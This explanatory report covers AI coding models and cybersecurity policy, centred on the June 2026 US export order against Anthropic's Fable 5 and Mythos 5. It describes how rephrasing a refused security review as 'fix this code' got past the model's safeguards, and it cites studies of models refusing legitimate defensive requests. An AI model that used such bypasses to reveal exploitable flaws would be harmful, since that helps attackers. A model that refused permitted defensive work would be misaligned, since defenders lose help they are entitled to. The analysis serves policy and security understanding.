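# Why governments worry about AI that helps with code: software flaws, backdoors and intelligence agencies

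## Software flaws, backdoors and jailbreaks: the basic terms

An AI model that is good at programming is also good at finding mistakes in programs, and some of those mistakes let attackers break into computers. In June 2026 this overlap led the US government to place export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government believed it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and seems to have been the only outside expert to read the underlying report, maintains that no jailbreak occurred, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Her own account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, says the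 researchers had simply asked the model to "fix this code".

Both sides were talking about the same few prompts. Part of their disagreement is over terms from computer security and AI safety, two fields that had little to do with each other until recently.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Most mistakes are not vulnerabilities. If a program prints the wrong date, for example, nobody can use that mistake to break in. *Vulnerability*, by CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of flaws, emphasizes what the attacker gains: actions "that wouldn't otherwise be available to them". Those range from reading someone's private data to causing physical damage.

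An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix it, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Once a flaw becomes known, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number in an international catalog. The number lets people be sure they mean the same flaw, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. Security workers often say "a CVE" to mean the flaw itself.

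A recent case shows how these fit together. Linux is the operating system on most of the world's servers, and its core, the kernel, keeps copies of recently used files in memory to save time. In 2026 a researcher found that any ordinary user of a Linux machine could overwrite the memory copy of any file that user was allowed to read, four bytes at a time. Certain Linux programs run with the administrator's powers no matter who starts them, so an attacker can take over the machine by altering one of these in memory and then starting it. The whole exploit fits in a 732-byte script. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) points out that the attack defeats the usual checks for tampering, because the file on disk does not change.

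The researcher was Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, who used the firm's AI tool for analyzing source code. The flaw became known as Copy Fail. *A critical Linux kernel vulnerability that remained hidden for nine years*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, traces it to three independent kernel changes made between 2011 and 2017. Most of the dates below come from UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), and the May dates come from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) and CyberInsider.

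| Date | Event | Is there a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | An optimization completes the flaw | No; it is a zero-day |
| March 23, 2026 | Lee reports it to the kernel's security team | No, but the maker now knows |
| April 1 | Developers add a patch to the main version of the kernel | Yes, in that version |
| April 22 | The flaw receives the number CVE-2026-31431 | Yes, in the newest kernels |
| April 29 | Theori announces the flaw to the public | Older kernels still have none |
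| April 30 | First reports of real attacks | Depends on the supplier |
| May 1 | The US government lists the flaw as exploited | Depends on the supplier |
| May 15 | Deadline for US civilian agencies to deal with it | Only where someone has installed it |

Attackers could in principle have used Copy Fail on a given machine at any time from 2017 until its owner installed the patch. For almost nine years, the only protection was that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had noticed the flaw. The announcement created a different danger, because the flaw was now public and many machines were still unpatched. James (2026), replying on a security mailing list on the evening of April 29, warned that kernels older than version 6.18 had no fix. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* likewise noted that some major distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that most people run) had not yet shipped one.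 Even an installed patch may not take effect until the machine is restarted, which is why the Canadian alert told administrators to reboot.

To use Copy Fail, an attacker must already have some access to the machine, even if only through an ordinary account. Attackers get around such limits by chaining flaws, using one to get in and another to take control, and the Canadian alert described Copy Fail as more serious for this reason.

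The press uses some of these terms loosely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel* appeared more than five weeks after the kernel's developers learned of the flaw, so the flaw was strictly no longer a zero-day. The article reports that Theori published its exploit so that defenders could test their systems and check that the patches worked. Attackers could run the same script, and reports of attacks came within about a day. Security people call such things dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. Much of the argument about AI and code is about how far one can help defenders without helping attackers.

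### Backdoors, and why they are hard to tell from mistakes

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that someone put there on purpose. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body the US Congress set up to study cyber policy, called it "an intentionally designed vulnerability", a definition included in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. NIST's *backdoor*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, is broader and covers any undocumented way of gaining access, whether or not it was intentional. TechTarget's *backdoor (computing)* also includes access that developers forgot to remove, and even plain programming errors.

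The strict sense of "backdoor" is the useful one for suspicions about governments because it separates planted flaws from accidental ones. A patch is enough to fix an accidental flaw, but if someone planted it, the saboteur is still in place after the patch and may have planted others.

An accidental flaw and a deliberate backdoor can be identical in code. Suppose that a program in C, the language in which most of the Linux kernel is written, uses a variable called `uid` to record who the current user is, with 0 standing for the administrator. The expression `uid == 0` checks whether the user is the administrator, while `uid = 0` makes the user the administrator. A programmer can easily leave out the second equals sign by mistake, and a saboteur has good reason to leave it out on purpose because it looks like an accident. In both cases, the computer runs the line in the same way, the same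 exploit works against it, and the same one-character patch fixes it.

Official vocabulary mostly reflects this. InterPARES Trust's entry for *vulnerability* lists poor design, incomplete testing and malicious intent as possible sources. The CVE catalog numbers planted flaws the same way as other flaws. For example, the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, is CVE-2024-3094. The test that led to the June order also mixed ordinary and planted flaws. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave the models open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities, and asked them to "fix this code" in both cases.

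Investigators who want to establish intent therefore have to look beyond the flawed code. They can ask who submitted the change and under what name, whether the stated reason for it holds up, whether anyone tried to disguise the code, and whether anyone was using the flaw before it was discovered. For Copy Fail, such evidence points to an accident. The last of the changes had an ordinary purpose, and a plot that needed three separate changes over six years would have been strange. But nobody could have ruled out a plot from the finished code alone.

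TechTarget mentions research from 2016 on how someone could choose the prime numbers in an encryption scheme so that they could break it later. Nobody can tell from a number why someone chose it. So when people claim that an agency planted a given flaw, the flaw alone can neither prove the claim nor clear the agency.

### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

The remaining terms concern AI. Developers add safeguards to capable models. For Fable 5, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes training the model to decline dangerous requests, analyzing past use for signs of misuse, and running safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level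 model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. Some requests are clearly harmful, such as one for a chain of working exploits. Others are ambiguous. The standard example is a request to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which a defender and an attacker would word the same way. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block both kinds, and also to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin". The company knew this would annoy people doing legitimate work.

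A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to block, but definitions differ. Anthropic counts any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, while Bengio and colleagues mean prompts designed both to bypass safeguards and to make the system produce harmful content. A prompt that gets through the safety margin but produces a harmless answer is a jailbreak under Anthropic's definition, because a safeguard failed, but it hardly counts as one under the narrower definition. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a jailbreak occurred.

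Under either definition, a jailbreak is a failure of a safeguard, while skill with code is a property of the model whether or not a safeguard exists. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with fewer safeguards. A partner who wants Mythos 5 to find flaws can simply ask it to, without a jailbreak.

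A jailbreak therefore cannot add to a model's skill. At most it gives the user access to skill the model already has, which may be little. Capability gain is what matters for security, meaning what the model or the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. Safeguards also depend on the maker staying in control. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them without the maker's supervision, so a user can switch off an outside classifier or never install it.

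A developer also cannot easily remove the dangerous part of the skill and leave the rest. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could request patches to learn where the flaws are, as Kahn (2026) observed in *Fix this code*. A developer can train a classifier to flag certain requests, but writing a good patch takes largely the same knowledge as writing an exploit.

### What governments might be afraid of

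Four US government bodies come up again and again in this subject:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications, which includes breaking into computer systems, and also protects the government's own most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure, and keeps the public list of flaws that attackers are already using.
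- The Department of Commerce administers export controls and issued the June order.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and has tested the safeguards on Fable 5.

When officials worry about a model that is good at code, they may have any of three quite different things in mind.

The most familiar fear is that attackers will use models to find and exploit flaws. If a criminal had found Copy Fail with an AI tool before Lee did, the kernel's developers would have received no report and released no patch. Government officials reasoned similarly in June, according to CyberScoop, concluding that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. Attackers certainly use AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, opens its findings with two cases involving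 stolen passwords and malware built to escape detection. But neither case depended on a newly found flaw, so they are weak evidence for this particular fear.

A second fear is that defenders will use models to fix flaws that intelligence agencies rely on. People attribute this fear to agencies more often than agencies voice it. Agencies keep some vulnerabilities secret so that they can use them. If an agency had known about Copy Fail since 2018 (nothing in the public accounts suggests this), it would have lost a way into a great many machines because of Lee's report. This fear doesn't involve jailbreaks, because the harm to the agency would come from software owners using the model as its maker wants.

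Finally, models may themselves write weaknesses or backdoors into software. If a model had written the 2017 optimization, the flaw might have been an honest mistake or the result of someone tampering with the model's training, and the code would look the same either way. A classifier meant to detect suspicious requests would be little help, because the programmer would have asked for something ordinary.

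## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 less than four days after releasing it, to comply with the government's order. The company brought it back on July 1, after adding a safeguard and making promises about future models. The dates and times (Eastern) in the table come mostly from Anthropic's statement on the night of the order, its later post on bringing the models back, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

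| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | A Commerce Department letter bars all foreign nationals from both models |
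| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| June 26 | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for an approved list of organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access, worldwide in the case of Fable 5 |

### From a ban on foreigners to a shutdown

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a license to supply either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

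US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore counted the same as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the exchange is accurate, Lutnick intended the rule about foreigners to take the models off the market.

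A warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, triggered the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy did so that day, and added that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models were a concern. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials that evening and the next morning.

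The government may have partly prompted Amazon's tests. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon has said little in public. A spokesperson quoted in *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

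The two sides give different accounts of Friday, June 12. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then reluctantly issued the order. In the Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic said in the same article that officials demanded the company take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes but gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides agree that officials asked for the model's removal and that Anthropic had not removed it when the letter came, but they disagree about whether officials had explained what was wrong.

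They also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to the company told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. The source who spoke to Axios made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had given notice of the release several times and nobody had objected.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon's report is unpublished. What the public knows about its contents comes mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, to whom Anthropic showed it.

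According to Luta Security's account, written by Moussouris, the researchers used code with flaws they already knew about, some of them listed CVEs and others they had planted themselves. They gave the same prompts to Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus. Fable 5 refused to review the code "for security issues" but wrote patches when told to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the patches work. Moussouris considered all of this everyday work for defenders.

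Anthropic later expanded its description of what the technique had found. On June 12 the company wrote that it had seen the technique find "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence. By June 30 it had spent two weeks going through the report with the government and Amazon, and it now wrote that Fable 5 had identified "a number of software vulnerabilities" and in one case had produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

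This exploit demonstration is the main difference between the two accounts. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, and says the researchers played a large part in making them. But Moussouris and Anthropic could be describing the same code, because a direct way to test a patch is to attempt the attack and see whether it fails. For Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that let ordinary users alter protected files in memory, a test script would try to overwrite four bytes of such a file. The attempt would fail on a patched machine, but on an unpatched one it would succeed and so demonstrate the exploit. It is impossible to say without the report whether the Amazon researchers' scripts were of this kind.

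The accounts also differ on which flaws the model found. Anthropic called them "previously known", while Moussouris says that some of the code contained flaws planted for the test. Unless the researchers made the planted flaws easy to spot, finding them would be better evidence of skill, because the model could not have memorized newly written flaws. It may have seen flaws with CVE numbers in its training data, perhaps along with their patches. Neither account gives the number or difficulty of either kind of flaw.

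Moussouris and Anthropic also disagree about whether the request got around a safeguard and whether the behavior can be fixed. Moussouris wrote that it "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defense. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but admits that it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was thus too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but right that doing so would make the model less useful to defenders.

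Officials have described a far more serious finding. Fox Business, in a passage on the administration's concerns, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Neither Moussouris's account nor Anthropic's supports this. Moussouris read only the one paper, and the other five companies might have found something worse than Amazon did. But nobody has publicly described such a finding, and Anthropic said on June 12 that, as far as it understood, the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

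### Anthropic's retest

Anthropic next gave weaker models the tasks from the Amazon report. It found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, three versions of Opus, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos-level models.

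If this is right, Amazon's examples showed almost no gain in capability. An attacker looking for those flaws could have used Kimi K2.7, which a US export order to Anthropic does not cover.

Anthropic had a strong financial interest in the result, however. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, it had filed to sell shares to the public, and its best product was offline. Its post gives the outcome of the retest but not the prompts, the code or the number of attempts each model needed. Because the post names the models, anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Amazon and the government both have the report, and neither has publicly contradicted the result.

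The Amazon researchers' examples were evidently easy, so the retest could not distinguish a good model from a much better one. An official could accept every result and still worry that someone might give Fable 5 harder code, with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find, and ask it to "fix this code". The patch would reveal a flaw that Kimi K2.7 would have missed. Nobody has published a test of whether the request worked on such code.

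Anthropic's new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in the retest, so for Amazon's examples it probably changes little about what an attacker can learn. It would make much difference only for flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot find.

### The terms on which the models returned

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by the weekend after the order. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16, and that officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had said in its first statement that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and many AI security experts agree.

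The government eased the order without waiting for perfect safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, first reported by Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that a model reaches someone who should not have it. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

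Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the models. The government had approved by name the organizations that received Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and only its safeguards limited how they could use the underlying model's skill.

A third letter ended the controls on June 30. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter, reported for Reuters that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its own post, Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Although the controls had formally ended, the company was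 still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, many of them abroad.

In the same post, Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing center, tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the change and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That is awkward for the government, because the earlier safeguards were in place when Lutnick issued the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, published while the company still needed the government's goodwill. Strong safeguards can also have a weakness, and CAISI's opinion of the whole system does not settle how much the Amazon technique mattered.

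### The security experts' open letter

Many cybersecurity professionals thought the order was a mistake. On Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published a letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". More than 80 people had signed by the end of that day, and Kahn counted about 100 signers a day later, including people from Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Zoom.

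The signers argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good". They said defenders were already using other models, some of them open-source, for the same work, and that those models could review code much as Fable 5 had done for Amazon. The order would therefore take a tool away from defenders while attackers kept using the tools they had. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* points out that the order did not cover Daybreak, an OpenAI model with similar abilities to find and patch vulnerabilities. The signers added that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

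The signatures are good evidence of what working defenders think of their tools, but weaker evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris, who signed, wrote that the other signatories had not yet read it. The letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own claims. On June 30 the company wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", and that few human experts can match it. An administration official gave Axios much the same reason for leaving rival models alone, saying that they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic and the government agreed that the underlying model was exceptional but disagreed about whether the public could access those skills through Fable 5.

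### The reasons that officials have given

Just Security noted that the government has not published the order or its reasons. But reporters have seen the letter, and Bloomberg published a copy, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Freifeld reports that Lutnick warned in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick could name a danger without offering evidence for it.

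The order's wording may also be weaker evidence of officials' motives than it seems. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick in a letter that the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They understood the order to rest on a rule about "military intelligence end use". If so, Lutnick had to assert such a risk to use the rule, whatever else officials had in mind. The members asked for the facts behind the assertion and any technical evaluations, and asked whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard.

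At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that another part of the department, CAISI, did such assessments. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and said that no such review was necessary.

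Kessler's explanation is hard to reconcile with that of Sacks, who focused on the jailbreak and Amodei's alleged refusal. Both could be true if the government assessed the Amazon finding in the day or so before it sent the letter, or if it had already assessed Mythos and the finding led it to act. No such assessment is public. In August, five Democratic senators still described the original concern as "undisclosed" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

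Unnamed officials and sources have given further reasons that are harder to check. One told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the Amazon technique. If true, this would be a strong reason for urgency, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

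A *Washington Post* report, which Herrera and Nolan summarize, suggests that the trouble began before Fable 5 was released. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when the government asked. Other news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the *Post*, the episode damaged trust, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. On this account, Amazon's warning prompted the order, but the underlying worry was about who had Mythos rather than about jailbreaks.

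### The motives that others infer

Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, doubted that security was the whole reason for the order. In a June statement to CyberScoop, he said the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". He said this raised the question of whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order.

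The hostility is well documented. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", which kept its models out of military contracts. Kahn also cites an Axios report that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic may have made matters worse by consulting her. If officials judged a technical review by the reviewer's politics, that somewhat supports Warner's suspicion.

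Other facts suggest that the order was not simply the result of a grudge. Sacks denied that it was connected to the Pentagon dispute. On June 26 OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though at the government's request rather than under an export order. The controls on Anthropic ended after eighteen days, on terms the company could accept. Warner had softened his position by August, when the senators conceded in their letter that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns".

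An official can dislike the company and also sincerely fear its model, and the public evidence is not enough to tell the two motives apart. There is less evidence for the suspicion that intelligence agencies were protecting flaws they use themselves. The NSA reportedly pushed for controls, which is consistent with that motive, but no official in these accounts, named or unnamed, gave it as a reason.

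## When asking for a code fix counts as a jailbreak

Officials treated the Amazon finding as a breach of Fable 5's safeguards, while Katie Moussouris saw it as ordinary maintenance work. Which view is right depends on what a code fix contains and how much of it an attacker can use.

### What a fix and its test give away

Suppose a program asks visitors for their name over the internet and copies the answer into memory with room for 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to check its length. If someone sends 200 characters, the last 136 overwrite whatever the program keeps next to that space. Programmers call this mistake a buffer overflow, and it is one of the oldest kinds of vulnerability.

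The program's owner gives the file to an AI model and types "fix this code". The model adds a line that rejects any name longer than 64 characters. The owner never mentioned security and may not have known the file had a flaw. But anyone who compares the old file with the new one can see where the flaw was and what kind of input triggers it.

The owner should then test the fix by sending the program a name that is too long. A short name would prove nothing, because the old program already handled short names. The test is good only if the old program fails it, so the test script has to contain an input that triggers the flaw. The new version will return an error message, while the old version will probably crash.

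Crashing someone else's program can do real damage, but most attackers want to control it, which takes much more work. They would have to find out what lies beyond the 64 characters, then choose extra characters that change something useful instead of just wrecking the program. Modern systems deliberately make this harder, for example by rearranging memory each time a program starts. The attacker also needs a target that still runs the old version.

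Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, includes a test of how far models can get from crashing a program toward controlling it. Anthropic switched off the safeguards and gave the models open-source programs without hints about where the flaws were. A model earned 0.2 points for a crash and 1.0 for taking control of which instructions the program runs next, with three steps in between. The test script for the name program would earn 0.2. Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80.0% of trials, and the less capable Claude Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. Out of roughly 830 starting points, Mythos 5 reached the top score 13 times and Opus 5 four times.

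With other flaws, such as Copy Fail and the line of C code with the missing equals sign, a script that tests the fix is also a working exploit. To test the fix for the C code, a script would run that line as an ordinary user and check that the user has not become the administrator. On an unpatched machine, the same script would carry out the whole attack. The Amazon researchers' test scripts could therefore have done anything from causing a crash to taking control, depending on the flaw.

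### Jailbreak by rule and jailbreak by harm

The broad definition of a jailbreak covers any case where the model did something its safeguards should block, while the narrow one covers only cases where the user obtained a dangerous capability.

Anthropic used both definitions in June. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a company spokesperson replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

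On June 30, Anthropic used the rule-based definition and sorted jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks something very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of dangerous behaviors. The company considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then to be minor.

The Amazon researchers did jailbreak Fable 5 in the sense that they got around a rule, because it found flaws in code that it had just refused to review. The case hardly counts as a jailbreak if the test is harm, because weaker models also found the flaws in Anthropic's retest. Moussouris objects that defenders need to be able to ask for such fixes, which is a good reason to think the rule was wrong, but Fable 5 had still refused the first request.

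One drawback of defining a jailbreak by a company's rules is that the rules change. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, allowed every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which people write programs. The security firm Trajectory Labs tested its safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the testers had only got the model to identify and patch a flaw, and Anthropic noted that its policy permits this. Anthropic would have said the same in September about most of what the Amazon researchers did in June.

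Defining a jailbreak by its harm requires someone to measure that harm, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a more worrying finding than Amazon's. SC Media reported in its coverage of the launch that the Institute's testers took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, they had extended it to malicious tasks with several steps. This seems a much stronger candidate for a harmful jailbreak than "fix this code", and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later view that every reported jailbreak was minor.

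### Four categories of request and a safety margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the model's classifiers were supposed to block. It divides cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
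| High-risk dual use | Trying to break into a client's systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

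Answering prohibited requests helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. High-risk requests, by contrast, include many things that security professionals are paid to do every day. For example, a company may hire a team to break into its own network using the same methods a criminal would. Anthropic writes that context separates the two cases: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

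"Fix this code" can belong to any of the last three categories. If the file contains a simple mistake, like the missing length check, the request is benign. If it contains a less obvious flaw that other models could also find, the request is low-risk dual use. If only Fable 5 could find the flaw, the request is high-risk. The user types the same three words in each case and may not know which one applies. A classifier can examine the model's answer as well as the request, but the answer doesn't show whether another model would have found the same flaw.

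Anthropic uses the safety margin to deal with this uncertainty. The classifiers block requests that don't look clearly safe, so they catch more of the harmful requests that look innocent. The margin also makes many jailbreaks less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only material that is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the Amazon finding falls within it.

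But a wide margin also leads to more cases that count as jailbreaks, because the more harmless behavior a company blocks, the more often someone will obtain harmless behavior it meant to block. Anthropic's caution led Fable 5 to refuse the security review when the Amazon researchers first asked, and that refusal made its later answer look like a breach.

### What false refusals cost defenders

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests its new classifier blocks during routine coding and debugging. In a second post, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that routine coding and debugging is "the daily work of defense". She added that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and will get the weaker model that answers when Fable 5 is blocked.

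An outside test suggests the original safeguards were already very strict. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. But these were benchmark questions, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model would refuse a defender at work.

The best measurements of refusals in real defensive work involve older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Teams of American students in the competition protect live computer systems against professional attackers, so all of the requests were legitimate. The three models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were all from 2024, and they refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama, an open-weight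 model, least often, at 6.6%.

The models refused some of the most important tasks most often. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer before an attacker uses them, and 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software. They refused none of the requests to analyze logs, a task that rarely involves attack-related words. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

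Models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that included a claim of permission, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), but only 11.6% of requests without one. The claims themselves seem to have caused much of this difference, and not just the fact that students may have explained themselves mainly when asking for something sensitive. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

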